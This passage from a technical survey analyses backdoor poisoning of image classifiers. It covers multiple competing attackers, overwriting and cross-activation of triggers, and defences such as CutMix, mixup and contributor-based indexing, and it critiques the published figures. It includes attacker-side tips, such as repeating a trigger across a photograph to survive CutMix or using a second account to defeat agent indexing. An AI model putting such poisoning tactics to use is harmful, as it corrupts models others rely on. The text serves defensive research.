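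The ImageNet results are less consistent. With 10% poison and a shared label, BadNets, Blend and Nash exceed 90%, but Trojan reaches only 31%. Without a run using only Trojan on ImageNet, it's impossible to tell whether the other triggers interfered with it or whether the network learns that patch poorly at higher resolution.

### Why the random-pixel attackers did so much worse

Ten attackers who split 10% of the dataset equally have 1% each. This can be roughly compared with the 2021 experiment by Datta and colleagues, in which ten attackers had 1.2% each and a hundred had 0.12% each.

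| Share per trigger | Random-pixel triggers | Ten kinds of trigger, one label | Ten kinds of trigger, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 12.7% | 98.5% | 86.4% |
| About 0.1% | 9.3% | 82.9% | 65.7% |

The second row is a less fair comparison than the first because the earlier experiment had a hundred attackers at that share, while this one had ten. The first row, with ten attackers in both experiments, confirms that the size of the share cannot explain the gap, as the seven combined attacks had suggested.

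Model size cannot explain the difference either. Both groups trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the results for that network alone are 98.0% with one label and 85.9% with random labels. The larger transformer raises the mean mainly in the next-class scheme, from 78.5% for ResNet-18 to 93.6%.

Agreement on a target label explains at most part of the gap. The random-pixel attackers did badly even when they shared a target label, and eight of the ten triggers in the newer study hardly needed a shared one.

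The remaining possible explanation is the triggers themselves. The random-pixel triggers all came from one recipe, whereas most of the ten kinds have little in common, and the only two that are alike are the two that failed. Small size alone is not the obstacle, since OnePixel works well with a 1% share. Still, a scatter of randomly coloured pixels might take more examples to learn, and Datta and colleagues did not test a lone attacker with a share as small as 1.2%. Putting ten random-pixel triggers into the newer setup and training each one alone with the same 500 photographs would settle this.

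### Attackers who arrive one after another

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the triggers one after another, for ten epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data). OnePixel succeeded 91.85% of the time just after the model was trained on it, but this fell to 40.95% after training on BadNets and 2.48% after Trojan. Almost every earlier trigger weakened in this way, an effect they call overwriting.

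Some of the decline may be ordinary forgetting, because the experiment probably left the earlier poisoned photographs out of the training set. By the paper's definition they stay in, but if they had, OnePixel should have done about as well as it did when all the triggers were present from the start.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, provide the missing control. They planted a WaNet backdoor in a ResNet, then either planted a second backdoor with a different target or continued normal training. The first backdoor weakened in both cases, but clearly more when a second one followed. They conclude that successive backdoors tend to coexist if they share a target and collide if they don't. They attribute this to the network representing different triggers as similar anomalies, so that giving one trigger a new target label disturbs the labels of the others.

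The same resemblance can help attackers. Li and colleagues found that the Trojan patch made the Dynamic backdoor produce the attacker's label 93.66% of the time, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor 79.18% of the time. They call this cross-activation and attribute it to similar pixel patterns, since an algorithm optimised both triggers.

However, it's hard to separate cross-activation from the revival of an old backdoor. Li and colleagues treat the same BadNets figures, 45% and 100%, first as the rates at which Smooth and Dynamic activate the BadNets backdoor, and then as the success rates of BadNets itself before and after training on Dynamic restored it. The first reading means that an attacker can use someone else's backdoor, and the second means that a backdoor that seemed to be gone can come back.

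### Looking for one shortcut

Many detectors assume that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class. Neural Cleanse, for example, calculates the smallest change that would make the model classify photographs of other things as each class. With the yellow square in the dataset, "bird" needs a much smaller change than the other classes, so it stands out.

Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and three other detectors. All four worked well when the ten triggers shared a label, because one class still stood out. Their detection scores were nearly 50% lower under the next-class scheme and about 40% lower under random labels, and none identified the attackers' targets.

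Ten random targets cover six or seven of the ten classes on average. Most classes then have a shortcut, so the detector has no clean majority to compare them with. The next-class scheme also defeats the detector, because its trigger turns a deer into a dog but a cat into a deer, and no single small change sends everything to one class. Many targets are therefore a bigger problem for these detectors than ten triggers.

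Removal methods try to repair a model without necessarily finding the target. Fine-tuning trains it further on clean data. Fine-pruning also removes neurons that clean data rarely activates, and adversarial neuron pruning removes those most sensitive to disturbance. Neural attention distillation trains the model to imitate a cleaner copy, while Anti-Backdoor Model exploits interactions between triggers. The defender had 500 clean photographs. Li and colleagues say they tested eight defences, but they list four detectors and five removal methods in their setup. The means below are calculated from the figures for individual triggers because several published averages do not match them.

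| Defence | Attack success, one label | Attack success, next class | Attack success, random labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.4% | 87.8% | 93–94% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7% | 68.2% | 86.3% | 91–92% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% | 83–88% |
| Neural attention distillation | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 85–87% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% | 85–87% |
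| Anti-Backdoor Model | 25.7% | 48.7% | 66.2% | 89–90% |

Adversarial neuron pruning looks like either the best defence or one of the worst, depending on the labels. Under random labels, it raised Adv's success rate from 39.4% to 83.6% and BadNets' from 55.7% to 65.5%. Those two triggers had been weakening each other's attacks, and pruning part of the network may have removed this accidental protection.

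Combining defences worked better. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues first had the model unlearn the backdoors and then applied another defence, which reduced attack success to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%. In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried such combinations against two to eight triggers, and attack success averaged 1.9% to 4.4%. A detector designed for a single trigger left attack success at 12% to 18%.

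Their own method does not retrain the model. It measures how triggered photographs shift the activations h in the network's last convolutional layer and collects the main directions of that shift in a matrix V. When the model classifies a photograph, the filter replaces h with

h − 0.78 VVᵀh,

which removes most of the activation along those directions. With four triggers, filtering one direction left 50.25% attack success, while filtering ten left 1.92%. Even triggers with a common target, then, can occupy several directions inside the network, and a defence that removes only one will miss much of the attack.

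The full version filters eighteen directions and leaves 2.07% on average. But the defender needs samples that carry the attackers' triggers, which Chatterjee and colleagues themselves call a near-oracle assumption. Someone who pools photographs from strangers would not normally have them. All the triggers in these tests also share one target label, so the low figures are weak evidence about attackers who want different labels.

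### Independent attackers in federated learning

Federated learning mixes the simultaneous and sequential cases, because participants keep sending updates and an attacker may join for one round or for hundreds. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared one attacker with eight who had different targets. When the attackers took part in every round, mean success fell from 85.9% with one attacker to 76.8% with eight on CIFAR-10, and from 97.2% to 84.8% on MNIST. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, it fell from 94.3% to 0.02%.

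The server accepted ten updates per round, and each attacker apparently supplied one of them in both cases, so dilution is a less likely explanation here than in the pooled datasets. But honest participants went from supplying nine of the ten updates to two, and clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet also fell, from 52.9% to 38.3%. The collapse on Tiny-ImageNet may reflect a model that was failing generally.

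The CIFAR-10 result also suggests that similar triggers need not conflict. All eight triggers were 24-pixel rectangles in the same corner, differing only in their proportions, yet most worked. With enough rounds of training, a network can evidently learn fairly fine distinctions. But attackers who joined for a single round, ten rounds apart, largely erased one another's backdoors. Each attack reached a success rate of nearly 100% at its turn, but after all eight had finished, the mean was below 4% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

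Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, tested three attackers who did not cooperate and had different targets. With four older attack methods, the attackers' average success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 31% and 53%, and the most and least successful attackers were 80 to 93 percentage points apart. An average near a third usually meant that one attacker had succeeded almost completely and the other two had failed, so the model still contained a working backdoor.

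The interference had little effect on two newer methods. Both averaged 99.5%, with less than a percentage point between attackers, and one still averaged over 98% with five attackers. Its backdoors remained above 90% for 900 rounds after the attack ended. A defender therefore cannot count on interference to weaken every attack.

The general strength of the conflict remains uncertain. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed nineteen studies of backdoors that several participants plant in federated learning. They found that researchers rarely compare attackers with different targets to the same attackers sharing one target, which is the comparison needed to isolate the conflict.

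A defender can still use collisions between backdoors deliberately. In *Coward*, the server plants a harmless backdoor in the shared model as a watermark before sending it out. Honest training leaves the watermark mostly intact, but an attacker's backdoor tends to erase it, so the server rejects any returned model whose watermark has nearly disappeared. Against a simple attack by one participant, the method caught over 95% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected fewer than 10.5% of honest ones, even when the participants' data differed strongly. But it depends on the attacker's backdoor colliding with the watermark, and the newer attacks in *Infighting in the Dark* succeed because they collide so little with other backdoors.

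## Mixing images to weaken planted triggers

Several of the attacks above kept working alongside rival attacks, so a defender who pools photographs cannot rely on attackers to disrupt one another's triggers. Mixing is one of the easiest defences to use against the triggers themselves. The model trains on blends of two photographs instead of single ones. This requires a small change to the training code, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or decide which contributors look suspicious.

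The two main methods, mixup and CutMix, began as ways to make ordinary image classifiers more accurate. Datta and Shadbolt predicted that this kind of augmentation would lower accuracy on poisoned labels. CutMix roughly halves a lone attacker's success, but it usually leaves a weaker backdoor. Results conflict when there are several attackers.

### Two ways to mix a pair of photographs

Both methods start from two random training photographs, x₁ and x₂, with labels y₁ and y₂. Each label is a list of ten numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the photograph's class and 0s for the others. A random number λ between 0 and 1 sets the first photograph's share of the mix.

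Mixup averages the two photographs pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, a truck and a deer become a double exposure with the label "70% truck, 30% deer".

CutMix pastes a rectangle from the second photograph onto the first. Let M be a mask that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and let ⊙ again stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. Then

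x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) ran the first major test of both methods against poisoning in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They drew λ uniformly from 0 to 1 and made the rectangle w√(1 − λ) wide and h√(1 − λ) high, where w and h are the photograph's width and height, so the rectangle's area is a fraction 1 − λ of the photograph's. On a 32-by-32 photograph with λ = 0.75, the rectangle measures 16 by 16 pixels. Its centre is random, so part of it can fall outside the frame.

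An older method, cutout, leaves the rectangle black and keeps the first photograph's label unchanged.

### What mixing does to a small trigger

Suppose CutMix combines one of the attacker's photographs, a truck with a yellow square and the label "bird", with an ordinary deer. It keeps a fraction λ of the truck photograph. The square is small enough to treat as a point, so it survives with probability λ, and the mixture's label then gives "bird" a weight of λ. Across all the mixtures that still show the square, the average weight of "bird" is

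∫λ² dλ / ∫λ dλ = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The average is above one half because the square survives more often when the truck photograph fills most of the picture.

The remaining third goes to the class of the other photograph. If the ten classes are equally common, that class is "bird" a tenth of the time, which brings the average share for "bird" to 70% and leaves about 3% for each of the other nine. A model that learned only these averages would still answer "bird" every time it saw the square. Attack success counts only the model's top answer, so this dilution does not reduce it.

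CutMix doesn't make the square rarer either. If each photograph serves once as the background and once as the source of the rectangle in every pass through the data, its square appears in one of the two mixtures on average, which is as often as it would without CutMix.

The way CutMix sets the labels has a stronger effect. Suppose the model has learned to give "bird" 95% whenever the square is visible, and 5% to the other photograph's class. It is then trained on a mixture in which the square and a little of the truck fill a tenth of the picture and a deer fills the rest, so the label is 10% "bird" and 90% "deer". The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is 2.70 for the model's prediction, and the minimum possible is 0.33. Training therefore penalizes the model when any small patch has a large influence on its output.

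The table compares three ways of responding to the square, with the loss averaged over all mixtures that show it. The losses apply when the other photograph is not a bird and its class gets the rest of the probability.

| Probability given to "bird" when the square is visible | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always 95% | 1.03 |
| Always two thirds | 0.64 |
| Equal to the poisoned photograph's share of the picture | 0.50 |

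The last response fits the labels best, but it is hard to learn. The model would have to identify which parts of the picture came from the poisoned photograph and treat a truck's wheels there as evidence for "bird", but wheels anywhere else as evidence for "truck". A large network might still learn this despite CutMix, and it would then predict "bird" with full confidence at test time, when the attacker's photograph fills the whole picture.

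Mixing should do more to weaken a clean-label attack, which puts the square on real birds, because the birds' features already predict the label and cover much more of the picture than the square does.

Mixup does not discourage the model from relying on a small trigger in this way. When a poisoned image is mixed with another image, the square remains at a fraction λ of its strength, and the label gives "bird" the same fraction. The model can therefore learn to predict "bird" in proportion to the square's strength. A model that does so gives the full response when the attacker adds the square at full strength.

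### Triggers that cover the whole photograph

The argument changes if the trigger is a pattern of stripes or noise over the entire photograph. CutMix then keeps a fraction λ of the trigger and gives the attacker's label a weight of λ. Because these fractions match, training no longer penalises the trigger, and an intact copy should work fully at test time. Mixup fades the pattern and the label weight together, as it does with the square. On this reasoning, neither method should do much against such triggers. They are common, and made up at least four of the ten kinds that Li and colleagues combined.

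An attacker who prefers small squares could get much the same protection by scattering copies of the square across the photograph. A rectangle that replaces a third of the picture then removes about a third of the squares and a third of the label weight. But a person looking through the data is more likely to notice twelve squares than one.

An augmentation helps only if it disturbs the feature the model should not rely on. For hospital slides that may be the colour of the stain, so defenders vary the stain, and for text it may be the exact wording, so they paraphrase the text.

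### What CutMix teaches a simple network

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, analyzed mathematically what a very simple network learns when trained with CutMix. In their model, a picture consists of at least eight patches. One patch holds a feature that goes with the label, such as a cat's face for "cat". Another holds strong noise, and the rest hold weak noise. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. The network chooses between two classes by adding up a contribution from each patch.

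Without augmentation, the network learns a feature faster if more pictures share it, and memorises noise faster if the noise is stronger. It learns common features first, then strong noise, rare features, weak noise and finally extremely rare features. Once the network has memorised the strong noise in a picture, it classifies that picture correctly and learns almost nothing more from it. It therefore never learns the rare feature, and classifies new pictures containing one no better than chance.

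Cutout sometimes blanks out the strong noise, which lets the network learn rare features. It does not help with extremely rare features, because there are too many patches of weak noise to remove. A network trained with CutMix learns common, rare and extremely rare features.

A network that guesses on pictures whose feature it has not learned gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 1 minus half the share of such pictures. In one of Oh and Yun's simulations, 80% of pictures had a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one. For those shares, the formula gives 90% accuracy without augmentation, 97.5% with cutout and nearly 100% with CutMix.

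The proof for CutMix uses a change of variables. The loss is convex in the contributions of the individual patches, though not in the network's weights, so Oh and Yun could describe its minimum. At the minimum, every patch of a training picture contributes equally to the answer, whether it holds a common feature, a rare feature or noise, because CutMix labels mixtures by area. If one patch contributed more than the others, the network would be too confident about mixtures that contain that patch and little else from the same picture, and not confident enough about mixtures without it.

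Oh and Yun's result suggests how CutMix would affect a backdoor, though they did not study backdoors. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger into one patch of some correctly labelled pictures, and CutMix training gives the trigger the same weight as any real feature. In a triggered test picture with one real feature, the trigger then raises the score for the attacker's class as much as the feature raises the score for the correct class. Noise in a new picture has little effect, since the network memorised only the noise it saw in training, so the two scores are nearly equal. A real photograph of a truck has several features, such as wheels, a cab and a load, so the network would probably still classify it correctly if the trigger covered one patch, but would choose the attacker's class if every patch contained the trigger.

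If CutMix helps networks learn features that are too rare for ordinary training, as the theory implies, it may also help them learn rare triggers. An attacker with only a few poisoned photographs could then do better with CutMix than without it. The proof only partly covers this case, because even an extremely rare feature has to appear in many more than √n of the n training pictures, and √n is about 224 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

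The proof also uses a network with only two layers and two neurons. A network trained with CutMix memorises noise along with the features, which Oh and Yun say could hurt performance on real images. They found that the benefits of CutMix come late in training, so a short run may miss them.

### The first tests against a trigger

Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used a clean-label attack. They chose a target class at random and added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to its training photographs, leaving the labels correct. They then put the patch on test photographs from another class and counted how often the model gave the target label. They patched every training photograph of the target class in one version of the attack and a tenth of them, or 1% of the dataset, in the other. They averaged the figures over four runs.

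| Training method | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, a tenth patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

The results fit the arithmetic above fairly well. Mixup has no effect when the whole class has the patch, because the model can then infer the target class's exact share of the mixture from the patch's strength. CutMix reduces the attack's success by about three fifths in both versions. Borgnia and colleagues give a similar explanation, that CutMix can cut the patch apart or separate it from its photograph, while mixup always leaves it visible.

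The paper's abstract highlights a nine-point gain in clean accuracy, but most of that gain is probably a recovery of accuracy lost to the poisoning. If the target class is "bird" and every training bird has the patch, the model can identify birds by the patch alone and never learn what a bird looks like. It would then miss ordinary birds in the test set, which make up a tenth of the photographs. Missing all of them would lower clean accuracy from about 95% to 85%, the figure in the table. Oh and Yun's theory also predicts this for ordinary training, which learns the most common feature and then has little error left to correct. The model trained with CutMix evidently learned to recognize the birds themselves as well as the patch.

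When only a tenth of the class had the patch, the gain was one point. This setup is closer to a pooled dataset, where one contributor rarely supplies every example of a class. With CutMix, the attack still succeeded 23% of the time, far more often than a good classifier would confuse most pairs of classes by accident.

### Attackers who prepare for the mixing

Borgnia and colleagues also tested augmentation against adaptive attackers, using Witches' Brew, an attack without a trigger. The attacker picks one photograph that the finished model should misclassify, then makes faint changes to correctly labelled training photographs. An algorithm chooses the changes so that ordinary training on these photographs also moves the model towards the wrong answer for the chosen one. The attacker could alter 1% of the training set, changing each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

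The attacker needs a practice model to compute the changes. This model is trained normally in the basic attack, but in the adaptive attack the attacker trains it with the same augmentation the defender uses.

The comparison included three stronger defences. Four-way mixup blends four photographs instead of two. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each photograph, here using cutout, and trains on the copy the model handles worst. Differentially private training (DP-SGD) adds random noise to the training steps to limit the influence of any single photograph.

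| Defence | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Adapting to the defence helped the attacker in every case except CutMix, where the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 60%. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker cannot know in advance where CutMix will place the rectangle. But an attacker who knows about CutMix can still use the basic attack if it works better, so the higher figure, 75%, is the one that matters to the defender.

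By this standard, the attacker still succeeds 72% to 81% of the time against mixup, CutMix and cutout. These are also the only mixing or cutting methods that reduce clean accuracy by less than a point. The two augmentations that offer more protection, four-way mixup and MaxUp, reduce it by 4.6 and 6.0 points. Against an informed attacker, there was clearly a tradeoff between protection and accuracy, contrary to the paper's title.

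The figures are also imprecise. Each is an average over 20 runs, and in each run the attack on the single chosen photograph either worked or failed. A success rate of 60% then has a standard error of about 11 points, so the gap between CutMix's 60% and mixup's 72% could easily be chance. (Some of the figures, including 72%, are not possible with exactly 20 such outcomes, so the number of runs may have varied.)

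Borgnia and colleagues did not report an adaptive version of the trigger attack, such as a trigger that covers the whole photograph or a square repeated in many places. A follow-up, *DP-InstaHide* (2021), combines augmentation with differential privacy.

### CutMix on pooled data

Datta and colleagues used CutMix as a baseline for their own defences in their 2021 experiments. In one of those defences, agent augmentation, the defender plants extra triggers. The attackers changed the labels, and each trigger was a handful of random pixels in a small region. The results here are for CIFAR-10.

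| Attackers | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CutMix | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 45.8% ± 9.0 | 92.6% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 45.4% ± 3.0 | 30.6% ± 12.9 | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| 5 | 22.3% ± 1.4 | 17.8% ± 12.8 | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 12.7% ± 1.5 | 14.3% ± 13.0 | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| 100 | 9.3% ± 1.3 | 7.8% ± 18.7 | 74.5% | 72.7% |

CutMix halved the mean attack success rate with one attacker and cut it by a third with two and a fifth with five, but raised it slightly with ten. On MNIST, CutMix reduced the mean at every number of attackers, from 96.3% to 55.6% with one and from 8.6% to 3.2% with ten.

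CutMix's effect on the standard deviations matters more than its effect on the means. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations with CutMix are between 9 and 19 points, several times larger than without the defence. Datta and colleagues write that the low standard deviations show CutMix blocking all the attackers together. That is a fair description of the MNIST results, where the standard deviations with CutMix are below 3 points, but not of the CIFAR-10 results.

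With a hundred attackers, these figures limit how high or low the best attacker's success rate could have been. With CutMix, the mean is 7.8 and the standard deviation is 18.7, so the average of the squared success rates is 7.8² + 18.7², or about 410. The highest success rate must therefore be at least 410 / 7.8, or about 53%. Without CutMix, the standard deviation is much smaller, so no attacker could have exceeded about 23%. CutMix lowered the average, but at least one attacker's trigger worked more than half the time. For ten attackers, the same calculation gives a maximum of at least 25% with CutMix and at most about 17% without it.

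This is consistent with Oh and Yun's theory, which suggests that CutMix sometimes helps a network learn rare triggers. But each of the hundred attackers had only about 70 poisoned photographs, fewer than the theory covers. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the result. The table gives a standard deviation even for the lone attacker, so the figures probably combine several runs, and the 53% may come from just one of them.

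Datta and Shadbolt report better results in their follow-up paper on defences. In their experiments, the attackers' random pixels covered 40% of each poisoned photograph, and the model was a small network with 15,722 parameters.

| Attackers | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CutMix | Accuracy on true labels, no defence | Accuracy on true labels, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0% ± 22.0 | 12.8% ± 0.0 | 12.5% | 4.65% |
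| 5 | 28.5% ± 21.2 | 11.0% ± 1.9 | 13.5% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 21.0% ± 19.1 | 10.1% ± 7.6 | 11.5% | 44.0% |

CutMix reduced both the mean attack success and the differences between attackers. With five and ten attackers, attack success was close to 10%, and the model gave about half of the triggered photographs their true labels, so it was not guessing. If the tests again included photographs from the target class, an attack success near 10% suggests that the backdoors had, on average, disappeared. The 4.65% for two attackers looks out of place and may be a misprint for 46.5%.

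These results also qualify the earlier suggestion that dense noise hides the photograph from the model. Noise at 40% density evidently leaves enough of the photograph for a suitably trained network to recognise it about half the time.

The two papers' results are the opposite of what the argument about area predicts. With two attackers, CutMix reduced the success of triggers that changed only a few pixels by a third, and the success of triggers spread over the whole photograph by two thirds. However, ResNet-18 has about 700 times as many parameters as the small network, and it may have been able to learn the complicated rule that keeps a backdoor working under CutMix.

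The paper also does not make clear which photographs the defender mixed in the follow-up experiments. It describes applying CutMix within each training batch, which would include the attackers' photographs, but it also states that the augmenting defences used half of the defender's own data. If the defender mixed only its own clean photographs, CutMix never altered a trigger, and the protection must have come from what the network learned about ordinary images.

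Another set of results in the same paper does follow the predicted pattern. When trigger density and the share of poisoned photographs in each private dataset rose together from 40% to 80% and then 100%, attack success under CutMix rose from 12.1% to 19.2% and 29.3%. This could mean that CutMix is less effective against triggers that fill the photograph, but the attackers also poisoned more photographs, which would raise attack success whatever the trigger density.

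The last of these figures is doubtful for another reason. At 100% density, the trigger hides the photograph completely, so accuracy on true labels should be about 10%, but the paper reports 28.3%. Either the test triggers were less dense than the description implies, or something else in the set-up changed.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In Borgnia and colleagues' tests, CutMix lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point and sometimes raised it. In the 2021 pooled-data experiments with one attacker, it lowered clean accuracy by 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 points on MNIST. With ten and a hundred attackers, it lowered accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 and raised it on MNIST by 8.0 and 6.5 points respectively. The follow-up paper does not list clean accuracy for each defence.

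The loss in clean accuracy can cancel a small benefit. On the first BackdoorBench score, where using no defense scores 0.5, CutMix scores 0.69 against the single CIFAR-10 attacker from 2021. Against ten attackers it scores just under 0.5, because attack success did not fall and clean accuracy dropped slightly.

Datta and colleagues think that CutMix weakens genuine features along with triggers. They argue that it pastes features unique to birds, for example, onto images of trucks and deer, so the model comes to associate those features with the wrong classes. They give this explanation in an appendix and do not test it.

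The argument leaves out the fact that CutMix also mixes the labels. When CutMix pastes a bird's wing onto a truck, the label becomes partly "bird", so the model does not learn that wings belong to trucks. Oh and Yun's theory is also evidence against the argument, because it finds that training with CutMix learns more of the genuine features than ordinary training does.

Still, the claim has some merit, because a beak may take up no more of a photograph than the yellow square, and CutMix limits the influence of both in the same way. This could lower accuracy for classes that differ only in a small detail. It is less likely to explain an eight-point loss on CIFAR-10, whose classes usually differ in overall shape, and Borgnia and colleagues saw no such loss with the same network and dataset. Another possible cause is the shorter training run used by Datta and colleagues, whose 50 epochs may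 have been too few for the late benefits that Oh and Yun describe.

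## Defences that use knowledge of who contributed what

CutMix ignores who sent each photograph, but a defender who pools data usually knows which photographs are its own and which account sent each of the others. Datta and colleagues designed two defences that make use of having several contributors, agent augmentation and agent indexing ("agent" is their word for a contributor). Datta and Shadbolt later added a third, agent subspace. All three look strong in the published results, but those tests included no attacker with a second account and few natural differences between contributors. Another approach is to train a separate model on each contributor's data and combine the models' predictions by vote. This needs fewer assumptions and comes with a guarantee, but it reduces accuracy.

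### Planting harmless triggers

In agent augmentation, the defender simulates many attackers using its own data. In the 2021 experiments, the defender supplied 40% of the joint dataset. It left 40% of its own photographs unaltered and divided the other 60% among the simulated attackers. It gave each attacker a different random-pixel trigger and added that trigger to the attacker's photographs without changing their labels, so a truck with coloured specks was still labelled "truck".

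A lone attacker's poisoned photographs made up 12% of the joint dataset, and the defender's triggered photographs made up 60% of 40%, or 24%. If the model cannot tell one scatter of specks from another, it trains on two speckled trucks labelled "truck" for each one labelled "bird", so "truck" is the better guess. If it can tell them apart, the defender's photographs teach it nothing about the attacker's specks, and the backdoor survives. (The 24% is not certain, because Datta and colleagues also give the simulated attackers a poison rate of 0.2. If only a fifth of the 60% received triggers, the attacker's speckled trucks outnumber the defender's by five to two.)

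These are the results for CIFAR-10, along with those for agent indexing.

| Attackers | Attack success, no defence | Augmentation | Indexing | Clean accuracy, no defence | Augmentation | Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 92.6% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 45.4% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 89.4% | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 88.6% | 78.5% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 5.2% | 2.1% | 79.2% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
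| 100 | 9.3% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 74.5% | 71.0% | 82.1% |

Against one attacker, augmentation did far better than CutMix, which left attack success at 45.8%. Augmentation also held back every attacker when there were a hundred. Their success rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so even the most successful attacker could not have exceeded about 16%.

Clean accuracy falls by 13.7 points with one attacker. This large loss is hard to explain, because triggers of about eight pixels should not make ordinary photographs much harder to learn.

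Datta and colleagues attribute the defence's effect to backfiring, but the evidence favours a simpler explanation, that the model learns to ignore specks. Ignoring the specks should raise accuracy on true labels, while backfiring should leave it low. In the 2022 experiments with five attackers, augmentation raised it from 13.5% to 36.5%. Backfiring also depends on triggers that pull the model towards rival wrong answers, and the defender's triggers do not do this because they come with correct labels.

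### Which triggers to plant

Agent augmentation is a relative of backdoor adversarial training, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, developed for a single attacker. Their defender does not prepare its poison in advance. At every training step it splits the current batch of photographs at random into two parts. One part stands in for poisoned training data and the other for the pictures that an attacker wants the model to get wrong. The defender picks wrong labels for the second part and runs a real poisoning attack on the first, aimed at the model as it stands at that moment. It then trains on both parts with their original labels. As an equation, the defender looks for

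max over Δ of E[ min over xₚ of L(xₜ, yₜ, θ(xₚ + Δ)) ].

Here xₜ is a picture under attack, yₜ is the wrong label chosen for it, and θ(·) gives the weights after training on the data in brackets. The simulated attacker picks the poison xₚ to make the loss L on the wrong label small, while the defender's changes Δ are meant to keep that loss large.

This defence cut the success rate of Witches' Brew, the attack without a trigger that Borgnia and colleagues used, from 90% to zero in 20 trials, even though the attacker had prepared for it. With the milder augmentations, an informed attacker had still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

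Triggers were harder to defend against, because the defender has to guess what the trigger looks like. Geiping and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel trigger on 5% of CIFAR-10's training photographs, using a noisy checkerboard in one version and a Firefox logo in the other.

| What the defender pastes in | Attack success, noise trigger | Attack success, logo trigger | Clean accuracy (noise test) |
|---|---|---|---|
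| Nothing | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% |
| Larger patches of noise | 33.9% | 54.5% | 88.9% |
| A patch computed to be the worst case | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% |
| Pieces of other photographs | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% |

Noise patches defend against attacks that use noise but do little against those that use a logo. Patches cut from other photographs defend against both. Geiping and colleagues call that version equivalent to CutMix, although their procedure keeps the original label and CutMix mixes the labels. The worst-case patch took six hours to train and hardly helped.

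This is a serious problem for the agent augmentation results. The defender and the attackers drew their triggers from the same random-pixel recipe, so the 7.4% was measured with a defender who had guessed the kind of trigger correctly. An attacker who expects the defender to train on random pixels can use a logo instead. The smaller noise patches also did not lower clean accuracy here, and the larger ones lowered it by about three points, so most of the 13.7 points that augmentation lost in the 2021 experiment probably had some other cause.

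### Leaving out whoever asks

Agent indexing does not require the defender to guess the trigger. The defender trains one model per contributor, each on all the data except that contributor's. When a contributor submits a photograph for classification, the defender uses the model trained without that contributor's data. In the five-contributor example, the attacker's photographs go to a model trained on the other four contributors' 8,000 photographs, which has not learned to respond to the yellow square.

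With one attacker in the 2021 experiment, that means discarding the attacker's data and training on the defender's own 40%. The resulting model was never trained on the trigger and so has no backdoor. The 4.5% in the table is how often it happens to give the attacker's label anyway, which makes augmentation's 7.4% look quite good. Clean accuracy drops by five points because 60% of the data is discarded.

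In the bottom row, which has a hundred attackers, clean accuracy is 82.1% with the defence and 74.5% without it. Each of the defence's models is trained on all but 0.6% of the joint dataset, so it should classify ordinary photographs about as well as the undefended model. Nothing in the method explains the 7.6-point gain, and the undefended model may have trained badly.

An attacker who knows how indexing works can also defeat it by contributing from one account and sending queries from another. The model for the second account was trained on all the poison from the first, so the trigger works at full strength. Two attackers who share a trigger and a target label get the same result with one account each. Datta and colleagues acknowledge both problems and restrict the method to cases where the number of parties is known and signing up a new one is difficult.

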